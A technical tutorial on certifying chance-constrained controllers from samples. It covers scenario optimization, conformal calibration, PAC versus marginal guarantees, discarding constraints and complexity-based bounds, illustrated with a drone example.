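# Scenario optimization and conformal calibration for verifying controllers under chance constraints

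## Chance constraints and guarantees from samples

A chance constraint is a requirement that an uncertain system may violate, provided it does so with no more than a small probability set in advance. Engineers turn to such constraints when protection against every conceivable disturbance is out of reach, or would make a design so cautious as to be useless. In symbols,

$$P\big(g(x,\delta) > 0\big) \le \varepsilon .$$

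The vector x is the design, which consists of the d numbers an engineer can choose, such as controller gains. The symbol δ stands for what the engineer cannot choose, such as wind, starting position, or sensor noise, and P is its probability distribution. The function g takes a design and one realization of δ, and by convention a positive value means the design violates the requirement. The tolerance ε is the highest violation probability the engineer will accept, such as 0.01.

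Two methods can certify such a constraint from a finite sample of δ without assuming a particular form for P. Scenario optimization, which comes from control engineering, chooses x by solving an optimization problem that enforces the requirement only at the sampled values of δ. Conformal calibration, which comes from statistics and machine learning, leaves a trained predictor unchanged and chooses an error threshold from data held out of training. The formulas are very similar, but O'Sullivan, Romao and Margellos (2025), in *Bridging conformal prediction and scenario optimization*, found no clear connection between the two methods in the earlier literature.

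As a running example, consider a small drone that has to cross a room full of obstacles. One neural network, the controller, turns sensor readings into motor commands. Another, the learned dynamics model, predicts where the drone will be over the next few seconds. A rollout is one run of this closed loop from a sampled initial state, in simulation or on hardware, including any gusts and sensor noise. Each rollout is one scenario, meaning one sampled realization of δ. Let g be 20 cm minus the drone's smallest distance to any obstacle during the rollout, so that g > 0 means the drone came closer than 20 cm. With ε = 0.01, the constraint allows this in at most one flight per hundred in the long run.

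### Why nobody computes the probability directly

Checking the constraint exactly would require computing the probability on its left-hand side, but for the drone, the distribution P is unknown. In *Data-Driven Decision-Making and the Scenario Approach*, Campi, Carè and Garatti (2021) build their theory on the premise that a distribution exists but the engineer can learn about it only through observations.

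Even if P were known, the probability would be hard to compute. It is an integral over every component of δ, and a ten-second flight with a new gust every tenth of a second already has a hundred components. *Data-driven Decision Making with Probabilistic Guarantees (Part 1)* (2019), an overview of chance-constrained optimization, cites Khachiyan's 1989 result that multivariate integration of this kind is NP-hard, so no known algorithm does it efficiently in the worst case.

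*Verification of deep probabilistic models* (2018) describes two difficulties that compound each other when verifying a network like the one inside g. Confirming that a network meets a requirement over a whole set of inputs is NP-hard even approximately, and for a probabilistic model, computing the violation probability at a single input is already an intractable inference problem. Model checking and theorem proving examine every possible behavior of a system, but *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction* (Lindemann, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) identifies the complexity of learned components as the major bottleneck for the traditional model-based techniques. It turns to statistical methods whose guarantees cover most behaviors instead of all. *SAVER* (2024), a toolbox for verifying neural networks, likewise replaces the chance constraint with samples because evaluating it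 directly is generally impractical.

Counting violations in 200 rollouts gives an engineer an estimate of the violation probability, but not a bound on it. A drone with a 1% chance of violating the requirement in each rollout has a 0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 13% chance of completing 200 independent rollouts without a violation, in which case the estimate would be zero. The engineer needs a bound on the true probability that accounts for the randomness of the sample.

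### Choosing, calibrating, testing

An engineer can use a batch of rollouts for three different purposes, but using the same batch for more than one usually requires extra theory.

One use of the samples is to choose the design. The engineer adjusts x, perhaps a few gains and a speed limit, until the drone keeps its distance in all N sampled scenarios. This success proves little by itself, since the engineer tuned the drone to achieve it. Any certificate has to account for the tuning, and the size of the correction depends on how much freedom the engineer had in choosing the design.

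Another approach is to calibrate a margin around a fixed predictor. The engineer freezes the dynamics model, compares predicted with actual flight paths on held-out rollouts, and records the largest gap in each. The engineer then uses these gaps to compute a single margin, say 15 cm, by which the flight planner inflates every obstacle. The held-out data are used only to set this margin. A violation here means that the prediction error exceeded the margin, which is different from a near miss, and relating the two requires a further argument about the planner.

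Finally, the engineer can freeze everything, fly N fresh rollouts and count the k failures. This test gives a holdout bound, which is an upper confidence limit on the frozen controller's failure probability. If the engineer looks at the failures and retunes the gains, the limit from those rollouts no longer holds, because the rollouts have been used for design.

*Probably Approximately Correct Guarantees for Data-Driven Reachability Analysis* (Dietrich, Krasowski and Arcak, 2026) compares scenario optimization, split conformal calibration and the holdout method for enclosing the states a system can reach. Of the three, only scenario optimization produces a learned object and its certificate together; the other two quantify the uncertainty of an existing object. Producing both together helps when rollouts are hard to obtain because, as Campi and colleagues stress, validation uses data that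 could have gone into the design.

### The violation probability is random

Write S = (δ₁, …, δ_N) for the sample and x\*(S) for the design computed from it. The violation probability is

$$V(S) = P\{\delta : g(x^*(S),\delta) > 0\},$$

the chance that a fresh scenario breaks the requirement, with the design already in place. For a calibrated margin the definition is the same, with "the new error exceeds the threshold" in place of g > 0. Once S is in hand V is a definite number, though an unknown one. Before sampling it is a random quantity, because another day's rollouts would have led to another design. A pure test differs in this respect: the controller does not depend on the test sample, so V stays put and only the reported limit varies.

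Campi and colleagues illustrated this randomness with a simulation in which they knew P. They fitted the narrowest straight band that contained all of N = 100 data points, a design with d = 3 parameters (slope, offset and width), and computed V exactly. They repeated this 1,000 times with new data. The values of V were spread around a mean of 3/101, or about 3%, and none reached 11%. When they drew the data from a very different distribution, the theoretical distribution of V was exactly the same. This invariance makes certification possible when P is unknown, although for more general designs an upper bound that holds for every P replaces the exact distribution.

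One can control a random V in two ways:

$$\text{marginal:}\quad \mathbb{E}\,[V(S)] \le \alpha \qquad\qquad \text{PAC:}\quad P^N\{V(S) \le \varepsilon\} \ge 1-\beta .$$

The marginal guarantee bounds the average of V over all the samples the engineer might have drawn. If the engineer draws N scenarios, computes the design, and then draws one more scenario, the probability of a violation, taken over all N + 1 draws, is at most α. The PAC ("probably approximately correct") guarantee bounds V for the particular sample drawn. V is at most ε, the violation probability the engineer tolerates, except for unlucky draws of the N scenarios, which have probability at most β under Pᴺ. Conformal prediction usually comes with the marginal guarantee. For its PAC form, *PAC-style Bounds on the Conditional Validity of Conformal Predictors* (2026) credits Vovk (2012) and Duchi (2025).

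### A good average and a bad draw

Suppose the engineer calibrates the drone's margin on only ten rollouts and uses the largest prediction error as the threshold. An eleventh error is equally likely to hold any rank among the eleven, so it exceeds the other ten with probability 1/11. The average of V is therefore about 9%, and a marginal guarantee at α = 0.1 holds. But the threshold falls below the 85th percentile of the error distribution whenever all ten errors do, which happens with probability 0.85¹⁰ ≈ 0.197. So in about one calibration out of five, the drone exceeds its margin on more than 15% of flights for as long as the engineer keeps that margin, and the engineer cannot tell this from the calibration data.

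Kladny, Schölkopf and colleagues (2025), in *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications*, observed almost exactly this figure on real data. They calibrated a classifier of colon-tissue images at a nominal 90% coverage (coverage is 1 − V), using many separate calibration sets. With ten images per set, 19% of the sets gave less than 85% coverage; with 200 images, the shortfall had nearly disappeared. They explain that the marginal guarantee applies to someone who recalibrates on fresh data before each round of use, whereas hospitals calibrate once and then run the system for a long time. The same explanation applies to robots, since drone operators also calibrate once before long use.

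Larger calibration samples reduce the spread in coverage. According to Angelopoulos and Bates, in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021), 1,000 calibration points at α = 0.1 typically give coverage between 88% and 92%. This result depends on calibrating with held-out data, and the marginal guarantee alone does not ensure it. In *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024), Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates prove that for full conformal prediction, a variant that holds out no data, a pathological score can make V equal to 1 with probability close to α. The average error is still α, but nearly all of it comes from a few samples for which the predictor is always wrong.

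A marginal guarantee can be converted into a PAC guarantee, and vice versa. If V averages at most α, Markov's inequality gives P(V > ε) ≤ α/ε, so a marginal level of α = 0.001 implies a PAC claim with ε = 0.1 and β = 0.01. This conversion is conservative. Conversely, a PAC guarantee implies that V averages at most ε + β, because V exceeds ε only on draws of total probability at most β, and V is never more than 1.

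Even the PAC form bounds only an average, because the violation probability V averages over scenarios. If 10% of flights are gusty and the drone fails in all of those and no others, V is 0.1, and a certificate for ε = 0.1 is correct.

### Independent or merely exchangeable samples

Scenarios are i.i.d. (independent and identically distributed) when each follows the same P and knowing some of them gives no information about the rest. Exchangeability is a weaker condition, requiring only that every reordering of the sequence have the same joint distribution. All i.i.d. sequences are exchangeable, but not all exchangeable sequences are i.i.d. Shafer and Vovk's *A tutorial on conformal prediction* (2007) gives averaging over several i.i.d. distributions as the typical source of exceptions. One example is a day of drone flights where the weather is random but affects every flight alike. The flights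 are independent given the weather, but to someone who does not know the weather, one rough flight makes the next more likely to be rough.

The marginal conformal guarantee needs only exchangeability, because it rests on the ranking argument used above for the eleventh error, but PAC guarantees need more. Suppose the engineer has only eleven recorded gust profiles, shuffles them, calibrates on ten and flies the drone through the last. The sequence is exchangeable, so the new error still exceeds the other ten with probability 1/11. But the ten calibration profiles determine which one is left, so V = 0 if the worst profile is among the ten and V = 1 if it is the last. β therefore cannot be less than 1/11 for any ε below 1. Angelopoulos and colleagues explain that, in general, a PAC guarantee requires the sample quantiles to concentrate near those of the distribution, which exchangeability alone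 does not ensure. Campi and colleagues assume i.i.d. scenarios and concede that this is limiting.

### The binomial tail and the Beta distribution

For i.i.d. scenarios, most of the calculations come down to one sum. If an event has probability ε in each of N independent trials, the number of times it occurs follows a binomial distribution, and the probability that it occurs fewer than m times is the binomial tail

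$$\sum_{i=0}^{m-1}\binom{N}{i}\varepsilon^i(1-\varepsilon)^{N-i}.$$

The Beta distribution with parameters a and b lives on the interval from 0 to 1. Its density is proportional to tᵃ⁻¹(1 − t)ᵇ⁻¹ and its mean is a/(a + b). The identity that links them is

$$P\{\mathrm{Beta}(m,\,N-m+1) > \varepsilon\} = \sum_{i=0}^{m-1}\binom{N}{i}\varepsilon^i(1-\varepsilon)^{N-i}.$$

NIST's *Incomplete Beta Functions* lists the identity between binomial and beta tail probabilities in complementary form. To see why the identity holds, suppose N points are drawn independently and uniformly from the interval from 0 to 1. The m-th smallest point follows the Beta(m, N − m + 1) distribution. It is greater than ε exactly when fewer than m points are at or below ε, and the number of points at or below ε follows a binomial distribution with N trials and success probability ε.

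If V follows this Beta distribution, the distribution gives both guarantees. Its mean, m/(N + 1), is the marginal level, and setting the sum equal to β and solving for ε gives the PAC bound. For the ten-rollout margin, m = 1 and N = 10, so the sum reduces to (1 − ε)¹⁰. For the band fitted to 100 points, m = 3 and the sum at ε = 0.11 is 0.00077, which is consistent with 1,000 repetitions producing no V that large. For the same band and β = 0.001, Campi and colleagues obtain ε = 0.108, which is between three and four times the average of 0.03 because the PAC bound must hold, with confidence 1 − β, for the sample actually drawn.

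The integer m is the number of data points that determine the result. It equals d for a convex scenario program whose solution is always determined by exactly d sampled constraints, and r + 1 for a conformal threshold set just below the r largest scores. *Exact Risk-Complexity Laws for Projective Boundaries in Scenario Optimization and Distribution-Free Certification* (Calafiore, 2026) derives both cases from a single property of the sample. The same sum appears with m = k + 1 in a test with k failures, although V is then not random and the Beta distribution only supplies the confidence limit. For 200 rollouts without a near miss, solving (1 − ε)²⁰⁰ = 0.05 gives an upper limit of about 1.5% on the near-miss probability at 95% confidence, compared with the naive estimate of zero.

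## Scenario programs: optimizing over sampled constraints

To set up a scenario program, the engineer draws scenarios δ₁, …, δ_N independently from P and solves

$$\min_{x\in X}\; c^\top x \quad\text{subject to}\quad g(x,\delta_i)\le 0,\qquad i=1,\dots,N .$$

The set X contains the permitted designs, and cᵀx is the quantity to minimize, such as energy use or the size of a safety zone. After solving the program, the engineer gets the guarantee from a formula that involves only N, d, ε and β.

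The formula holds when X is convex and g is convex in x for every fixed δ, so if two designs both meet the requirement in some scenario, any weighted average of them does too. g can depend on δ in an arbitrarily complicated way. The dimension of δ does not appear in the formula, so the hundred gusts in a ten-second flight do not raise the number of scenarios needed. If a scenario imposes several requirements, the engineer sets g to the largest of their constraint functions, and the scenario still counts as a single constraint. When several designs tie for the lowest cost, a fixed tie-breaking rule picks one.

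*Uncertain convex programs* (Calafiore and Campi, 2005) proposed the scenario program as an alternative to two harder problems. The designs that satisfy a chance constraint can form a nonconvex set even when g is convex, which makes the original problem difficult to solve exactly. Robust optimization, which enforces the requirement for every possible δ, is also hard in general, and it can lead to a much worse objective value. In a deliberately extreme example from the paper, the minimized objective is one million for the robust design but zero for a design that may ignore a set of δ with probability one in a million. The scenario program, by contrast, is a standard convex program, but it was still necessary to determine how often its solution fails on a new scenario.

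### At most d scenarios fix the solution

Most of the sampled constraints do not affect the optimal solution. A support constraint is one whose removal changes that solution. With d = 2 and height as the cost, the solution is the lowest point of the region the constraints allow, typically where two boundaries cross. Removing either of those two constraints lets the solution drop, while removing any other has no effect.

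Calafiore and Campi proved that a convex program in d variables has at most d support constraints. Suppose it had d + 1. Removing the k-th and solving again gives a point x_k with a lower cost than the original solution x\*. Choose a cost level just below that of x\*, and let y_k be the point where the segment from x\* to x_k crosses it. By convexity, y_k satisfies every constraint except possibly the k-th.

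The d + 1 points y_k all lie in a flat space of dimension d − 1, so by Radon's theorem they split into two groups whose convex hulls share some point z. For any k, all the points in the group that does not contain y_k satisfy constraint k, and so does z, because it is a convex combination of them. Therefore z satisfies all the constraints at a lower cost than x\*, which contradicts the optimality of x\*. (Calafiore and Campi reach the same contradiction by lowering the dimension one step at a time.) Without convexity the argument fails and the number of support constraints can exceed d, which is why most learned controllers need different bounds.

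### The average violation probability

The limit of d support constraints leads to a marginal guarantee. Suppose an engineer draws N + 1 scenarios, sets the k-th aside, and solves the program with the other N. Let v_k be 1 if the solution violates the k-th scenario and 0 otherwise. The k-th scenario is independent of the other N, so the expected value of v_k is E[V] for every k.

Now consider the program with all N + 1 constraints. If the solution found without scenario k violates scenario k, then putting the scenario back must change the solution. Scenario k is therefore a support constraint of the larger program, and there are at most d of those. So v₁ + … + v_{N+1} ≤ d for every possible data set. Taking expectations and dividing by N + 1 gives

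$$\mathbb{E}[V]\le \frac{d}{N+1}.$$

For the straight band fitted to 100 points, this is the average of 3/101 seen in the simulations. The argument assumes only that the N + 1 scenarios are exchangeable, so its marginal form holds even if they are not independent. In conformal prediction, the same bound follows from a similar argument about ranks.

### From Markov's inequality to the exact distribution

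To get a PAC guarantee, Calafiore and Campi applied Markov's inequality to the average. This gives P(V > ε) ≤ d/(ε(N + 1)), so N ≥ d/(εβ) − 1 scenarios are enough. They tested the rule on a linear program with d = 2 and ε = β = 0.01, which requires 19,999 scenarios. A desktop solver easily solved the program, returning an optimal value of −1.5594, against −1.5590 for the exact robust solution. The rule's weakness is that making β ten times smaller takes ten times as many scenarios.

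A year later the same two authors brought the method to control engineering. Calafiore and Campi (2006), in *The Scenario Approach to Robust Control Design*, treated control problems that are generally hard to solve robustly, and gave an explicit bound on the number of samples. The bound on the violation probability from this stage of the work was

$$P^N\{V>\varepsilon\}\le\binom{N}{d}(1-\varepsilon)^{N-d}.$$

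To see why, suppose the program is solved with only d of the N scenarios. If the resulting design has a violation probability above ε, it satisfies all the other N − d scenarios with probability at most (1 − ε)^(N−d). The solution of the full program always comes from some such group of d scenarios, and there are C(N, d) groups, so the probability that its violation probability exceeds ε is at most C(N, d)(1 − ε)^(N−d). The N needed to bring this bound down to β grows only with the logarithm of 1/β. But the bound is loose because it treats every group's design as if its violation probability were exactly ε, when most designs based on only d scenarios are far worse and would violate some of the remaining scenarios.

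In 2008, Campi and Garatti, in *The Exact Feasibility of Randomized Solutions of Uncertain Convex Programs*, worked out how bad those designs are, and so removed the slack. Their theorem is

$$P^N\{V>\varepsilon\}\le\sum_{i=0}^{d-1}\binom{N}{i}\varepsilon^i(1-\varepsilon)^{N-i},$$

for every convex scenario program and every P, with equality when the program is fully supported, meaning that it has exactly d support constraints with probability one. No better bound can hold for all convex programs, because fully supported ones attain it.

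The proof for the fully supported case starts by grouping data sets of m scenarios according to which scenarios support the solution. Exactly d scenarios do, so there are C(m, d) groups, and by symmetry each has probability 1/C(m, d).

The same probability has a second expression. The first d scenarios are the supporting ones when the design they produce on their own satisfies the other m − d. If that design has violation probability v, this happens with probability (1 − v)^(m−d). Let F be the distribution of v for a design based on d scenarios alone. Then

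$$\int_0^1(1-v)^{m-d}\,F(dv)=\frac{1}{\binom{m}{d}}\qquad\text{for every } m\ge d .$$

These equations give all the moments of 1 − v, and the moments of a distribution on the interval from 0 to 1 determine it uniquely. F(v) = vᵈ satisfies all of the equations, so it is the distribution function for every problem and every P. For instance, with ten variables and ten scenarios, the design's violation probability exceeds one half with probability 1 − 0.5¹⁰, or 99.9%.

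To return to N scenarios, one keeps only the part of the integral where v exceeds ε:

$$P^N\{V>\varepsilon\}=\binom{N}{d}\int_\varepsilon^1(1-v)^{N-d}\,d\,v^{d-1}\,dv .$$

Repeated integration by parts turns this into the binomial tail. In other words, V follows the Beta(d, N − d + 1) distribution.

For programs that sometimes have fewer than d support constraints, Campi and Garatti grow a ball around the solution until it touches the boundaries of d constraints, and they count a scenario as violated if its boundary cuts into the ball. The exact formula applies to the ball, whose violation probability is at least that of the solution at its center, so the formula is an upper bound for the solution. This construction can fail when constraints coincide. In that case, Campi and Garatti shift every constraint by a small random amount, apply the result, and let the shifts shrink to zero.

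The improvement is large even in small problems. With d = 3, ε = 0.01 and β = 10⁻⁵, Markov's inequality requires 30 million scenarios, the 2006 bound about 3,400, and the exact theorem 1,650.

### A circle around a hovering drone

Suppose the drone has to hover over a mark on the floor for ten seconds. The engineer wants the smallest circle on the floor that the drone will stay inside on at least 99% of flights, so that people can stand safely outside it. Finding the smallest circle around the drone's recorded flights is a convex problem, although choosing the weights of its neural network would not be.

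The design has d = 3 numbers, the two coordinates (a, b) of the center and the radius R. Write p_t(δ) for the drone's horizontal position at time t in rollout δ. The scenario program is

$$\min_{a,b,R}\;R\quad\text{subject to}\quad \max_t\,\lVert p_t(\delta_i)-(a,b)\rVert\le R,\qquad i=1,\dots,N .$$

The distance from a given point to the center is a convex function of the center, and so is the largest of several such distances. A large enough R always satisfies the constraints, and the smallest enclosing circle is unique, so the theorem applies.

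The engineer sets ε = 0.01 and β = 10⁻⁵ and checks whether N = 1,650 is enough. With d = 3 the sum has three terms:

$$0.99^{1650}+1650\,(0.01)\,0.99^{1649}+\binom{1650}{2}(0.01)^2\,0.99^{1648}$$

The three terms are 0.06 × 10⁻⁶, 1.05 × 10⁻⁶ and 8.72 × 10⁻⁶, and their sum, 9.8 × 10⁻⁶, is just under β. Campi and Garatti use the same numbers for a disk around 1,650 random points in the plane.

The engineer then records 1,650 hovering flights and solves the program. Suppose the radius comes out at 38 cm. The engineer can then certify, with confidence 1 − 10⁻⁵, that the drone will leave this particular circle on at most 1% of future flights. Averaged over data sets, the probability that a future flight leaves the computed circle is at most 3/1,651, or about 0.18%. N is the number of flights. A camera running at 100 frames per second records a thousand positions in each flight, but they depend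 on one another and together make up one scenario.

This program is not fully supported, so the true confidence is somewhat higher than the formula indicates. Campi and Garatti point out that, for their disk, if two points lie far apart and the rest cluster near the midpoint between them, those two points alone determine the circle. When each sample is a whole flight, a single flight with one long drift from side to side could determine it. Bounds computed after solving, from the number of support constraints found, can take advantage of such cases.

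### Discarding scenarios

A single strong gust can determine the radius of the circle. Discarding r of the N scenarios and solving with the rest lowers the objective value and raises the violation probability.

The engineer cannot apply the theorem to the N − r scenarios that remain, because after deliberate selection they are no longer independent draws from P. *On the exact feasibility of convex scenario programs with discarded constraints* (Romao, Papachristodoulou and Margellos, 2020) works through a one-dimensional case that can be solved exactly. The problem is to find the smallest x that is at least as large as each of N numbers drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and the r largest numbers are then discarded one at a time. The solution becomes the (r + 1)-th largest number, and V = 1 − x has mean (r + 1)/(N + 1). For N = 100 and r = 9 the mean is 9.9%, whereas treating the 91 remaining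 numbers as an ordinary sample would give 1/92, or 1.1%.

The first general answer came from Campi and Garatti (2011), in *A Sampling-and-Discarding Approach to Chance-Constrained Optimization*:

$$P^N\{V>\varepsilon\}\le\binom{r+d-1}{r}\sum_{i=0}^{r+d-1}\binom{N}{i}\varepsilon^i(1-\varepsilon)^{N-i}.$$

It holds for any removal rule, provided that the final solution violates every discarded scenario with probability one. The rule can be an exhaustive search for the r scenarios whose removal improves the objective the most, which quickly becomes too slow, or a greedy search that makes the best removal at each step.

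Campi and Garatti demonstrated the trade-off by fitting the narrowest strip centered on a cubic curve (d = 5) to 2,000 data points. The strip containing every point had a width of 6.08 and a certified violation probability of 1.7%, at β = 10⁻¹⁰. Greedily discarding ten points cut the width to 4.32 and raised the certified probability to 3.1%. Discarding ninety cut the width to 2.06 and raised the probability to 9.7%. The first ten removals narrowed the strip far more per point than the next eighty, as one would expect when a few outliers determine its width.

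The binomial coefficient in front of the sum appears because the bound allows any removal rule. If we fix r indices before seeing the data, the other N − r scenarios give a solution whose V is, at worst, distributed as Beta(d, N − r − d + 1). Given V, this solution violates all r scenarios at the fixed indices with probability Vʳ. Integrating Vʳ against this distribution over V > ε and multiplying by the C(N, r) ways to choose the indices gives exactly the bound above. This total counts some data sets more than once, because several choices of r scenarios can each leave a solution that violates all the removed ones. A given rule makes only one of those choices, so the bound is too large.

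### Discarding in batches

Romao and colleagues avoid the multiple counting by prescribing the rule. Solve the program with all N scenarios and remove its d support constraints. Solve again, remove the d support constraints of the new solution, and continue until r scenarios are gone, where r is a multiple of d. For this procedure the coefficient disappears:

$$P^N\{V>\varepsilon\}\le\sum_{i=0}^{r+d-1}\binom{N}{i}\varepsilon^i(1-\varepsilon)^{N-i}.$$

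The reason is similar to the idea behind the 2008 theorem. The whole sequence of solutions can be reconstructed from the r discarded scenarios and the d that support the final solution. Romao and colleagues prove that no other set of r + d scenarios has this property. Each data set therefore belongs to exactly one of C(N, r + d) classes, and the earlier calculation applies with r + d in place of d.

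This calculation gives the exact probability that a new scenario would disturb the sequence at any stage. A new scenario can do so without violating the final solution, so the result is generally an inequality. It becomes an equality for fully supported programs under the condition O'Sullivan and colleagues describe, that every later solution violates the scenarios already removed. They also derive the corresponding mean bound, E[V] ≤ (r + d)/(N + 1).

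If a program has fewer than d support constraints at some stage, the engineer has to add other scenarios to bring the batch up to d. Romao and colleagues number the scenarios beforehand and add the lowest-numbered ones still available. For example, when the hovering circle touches only two flights, the engineer removes those two and the lowest-numbered remaining flight. The theorem requires non-degeneracy, meaning that the support constraints alone reproduce the solution at each stage. This can fail when constraints coincide, as they might if the drone often drifted into the same wall and stopped at the same spot.

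After ten rounds on the 1,650 hovering flights, r = 30. At β = 10⁻⁵ the batch bound gives ε = 3.8%, compared with 1% when nothing is discarded. The 2011 bound gives 4.5% for the same r, because its coefficient is C(32, 30) = 496 and the sum must therefore be 496 times smaller for the same β. The gap is modest because β affects ε only through its logarithm, but the coefficient grows quickly with d, reaching about 212 million for ten variables and thirty discards.

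The lower figure does not always mean a better design. A flight removed only to fill a batch usually lies well inside the circle, so removing it does not shrink the radius. The 2011 theorem requires all thirty discarded flights to end up outside the circle, so a greedy rule may well find a smaller circle. The batch theorem drops that requirement, but it does not guarantee anything about the objective value, and the final circle can depend on how the engineer numbered the flights.

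### Fixing r and the rule in advance

For each r, the theorem allows V to exceed ε on some unlucky data sets, whose total probability is at most β. These data sets may differ between r = 3 and r = 30. If the engineer keeps discarding flights until the radius drops below 30 cm, and then quotes the bound for the resulting r, that r depends on the data and may be one for which the data set is unlucky. Campi and colleagues picture the worst case as an evil oracle who recommends a bad option whenever there is one for the observed data.

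The remedy is to list the candidate values of r beforehand and add up their β's. Campi and Garatti did this for their strips, using ten values of r at β = 10⁻¹⁰ each, for a total of 10⁻⁹. An engineer comparing the hovering circles for r = 0, 3, 6, …, 30 has eleven candidates. At β = 10⁻⁵ each, all eleven certificates hold together with confidence at least 1 − 1.1 × 10⁻⁴, so the engineer can look at all the radii and then pick any of the circles.

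The removal rule may examine the data, as greedy and batch removal both do, but it must be fixed beforehand, so that each possible data set determines a single list of removals. For the batch bound, the numbering of the scenarios must also be fixed beforehand. An engineer who tries a hundred numberings and keeps the smallest circle has to add up a hundred β's. The 2011 bound is less strict because its coefficient already allows for every set of r scenarios that the final solution violates. With that bound, the engineer can even pick the outliers by hand, as long as r was fixed before the flights.

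## Scenario guarantees for non-convex designs and learned controllers

Suppose the drone's controller is a neural network with 5,000 weights, and the engineer trains all of them on sampled flights. The theorem for convex programs does not apply, because the average of two good sets of weights can perform badly, so the design problem is not convex. Even if the theorem did apply, with d = 5,000, certifying ε = 0.01 at β = 10⁻⁵ would take about 530,000 flights, and with fewer than 5,000 flights the bound would be vacuous for every ε.

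But d served only as an upper bound on the number of scenarios that determine the solution. An engineer who has already solved the problem can count those scenarios instead.

### Solving first, judging afterwards

Campi and Garatti proposed this for convex programs in 2018 and called it wait-and-judge. The number they count is the complexity s, the size of the smallest group of scenarios that gives the same solution on its own as the full sample does. In the form that Garatti and Campi (2021), in *The risk of making decisions from data*, give it, the guarantee is

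$$P^N\{V>\varepsilon(s)\}\le\beta .$$

Here both V and s depend on the sample. For each s below N, ε(s) is the only solution between 0 and 1 of

$$\frac{\beta}{N}\sum_{m=s}^{N-1}\binom{m}{s}(1-\varepsilon)^{m-s}=\binom{N}{s}(1-\varepsilon)^{N-s},$$

and ε(N) = 1. Paccagnan, Marks and colleagues (2025), in *Pick-to-Learn for Systems and Control*, print a short program that finds the solution by bisection. It uses an equivalent equation that is easier to read. If B is the number of successes in N independent trials with success probability ε, then ε(s) solves

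$$N\varepsilon\cdot P\{B=s\}=\beta\cdot P\{B>s\}.$$

With N = 1,650 and β = 10⁻⁵, a complexity of 3 gives ε = 1.33%. For a convex design with fifty variables, the older theorem based on d gives about 5%, so using the complexity cuts the certified violation probability to roughly a quarter if only three flights determine the design. For the hovering circle, d = 3 and the older theorem gives 1%, while ε(2) is slightly worse at 1.19%, even though it applies when only two flights determine the circle. The complexity bound is looser here because s isn't fixed beforehand and the guarantee has to hold for whatever value it takes.

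### Why the count works without convexity

The 2021 theorem covers any rule that turns scenarios into a decision, provided the rule meets three conditions. The decision must not depend on the order of the scenarios. It must stay the same when scenarios it already handles are added, and it must change when at least one added scenario is one it does not handle. Solving a program to its global optimum, with a fixed rule for breaking ties, meets all three conditions whether or not the program is convex.

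Earlier versions also required non-degeneracy, meaning that only one irreducible group of scenarios reproduces the solution. Non-convex problems routinely violate this. Garatti and Campi illustrate a case in which scenarios 1 and 2 together give the solution, and so do scenarios 1 and 3. Removing only scenario 2 or only scenario 3 leaves the solution unchanged, so a count of support constraints would include neither, even though the complexity is 2.

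Their proof rests on two facts. For a sample of m scenarios, let μ_{s,m}(dv) be the probability that the first s of them form the smallest group and that the resulting design has violation probability v. (Random labels break ties between equally small groups.) Then

$$\mu_{s,m+1}(dv)\le(1-v)\,\mu_{s,m}(dv),\qquad \sum_{s=0}^{m}\binom{m}{s}\int\mu_{s,m}(dv)=1 .$$

The first fact holds because the group can remain the chosen one after a new scenario is added only if the design satisfies that scenario's constraint, which happens with probability 1 − v. The second holds because exactly one group is chosen and, by symmetry, all groups of the same size are equally likely to be chosen.

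Garatti and Campi then search for the worst case among all measures that satisfy these constraints. There is also a direct route. Applying the first fact N − m times shows that μ_{s,m} is at least μ_{s,N} divided by (1 − v)^(N−m). Whenever v is above ε(s), the equation that defines ε(s) turns this into

$$\binom{N}{s}\mu_{s,N}(dv)\le\frac{\beta}{N}\sum_{m=s}^{N-1}\binom{m}{s}\mu_{s,m}(dv).$$

The probability that the certificate is wrong is the left side summed over s and over all v above ε(s). By the second fact, each of the N sample sizes from 0 to N − 1 contributes at most β/N to the right side, so this probability is at most β, regardless of the number of design variables.

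### Letting some scenarios fail

The engineer may prefer a design that gives up on a few bad gusts. Discarding does this with r fixed in advance. Garatti and Campi, in *Scenario optimization with constraint relaxation in a non-convex setup*, put a price on violations and let the optimizer decide how many to accept:

$$\min_{x\in X,\;\xi_i\ge0}\;c(x)+\rho\sum_{i=1}^{N}\xi_i\quad\text{subject to}\quad g(x,\delta_i)\le\xi_i,\qquad i=1,\dots,N .$$

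The slack ξᵢ is the amount by which scenario i violates the requirement, and ρ is the penalty per unit of slack. When ρ is very large, the problem reduces to the ordinary scenario program.

Every violated scenario now counts toward s, along with the fewest others needed to reproduce x. The theorem's third condition requires the decision to change when a new scenario is violated, but adding such a scenario might leave x unchanged. Garatti and Campi therefore define the decision as x together with the number of violated scenarios. A subset of the scenarios can reproduce that number only if it includes all the violated ones.

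They tested this on a linear system with an uncertain matrix. The task was to choose five inputs, each a whole number from −10 to 10, that bring the state within a distance h of the origin, with h as small as possible. The whole-number inputs make the problem non-convex. They used N = 1,000 sampled matrices and β = 10⁻⁷:

| Price ρ | Distance h | Scenarios violated | Complexity s | ε(s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
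| 1 | 0.27 | 0 | 7 | 3.58% |
| 0.5 | 0.26 | 1 | 10 | 4.15% |
| 0.1 | 0.16 | 9 | 17 | 5.36% |
| 0.05 | 0.12 | 19 | 27 | 6.93% |
| 0.01 | 0.07 | 99 | 148 | 22.38% |

Garatti and Campi lean toward ρ = 0.1, which shrinks the distance by about 40% compared with ρ = 1 and adds less than two percentage points to the bound. Comparing five values of ρ multiplies β by five, which hardly matters when β is 10⁻⁷. The share of violated scenarios would have been a poor guide to the risk, because it was zero in the first row, where the certified bound is 3.58%.

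### Small subsets that reproduce the decision

Learning theorists know this idea as sample compression: if a few samples are enough to rebuild a decision, the remaining samples act much like a test set. The simplest version reuses the 2006 argument for convex programs, with s in place of d and an equal share of β for each possible size:

$$\binom{N}{s}(1-\varepsilon)^{N-s}=\frac{\beta}{N}.$$

This also needs no convexity, but it is loose. For s = 148 in the example above, it would give about 40% instead of 22%, even if the design had violated none of the scenarios outside the group.

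The difference is due to stability. In the scenario setting, deleting any samples outside the chosen group does not change which group is chosen. Compression schemes with this property are called preferent, and the sharper ε(s) is valid for them. Carè, Campi and Garatti (2026), in *Scenario Approach with Post-Design Certification of User-Specified Properties*, quote an explicit formula in which the bound exceeds s/N by at most order √(ln N / N), whatever s is. So if the complexity is a small fraction of a large sample, the certified violation probability is small too, even for a design with a million parameters.

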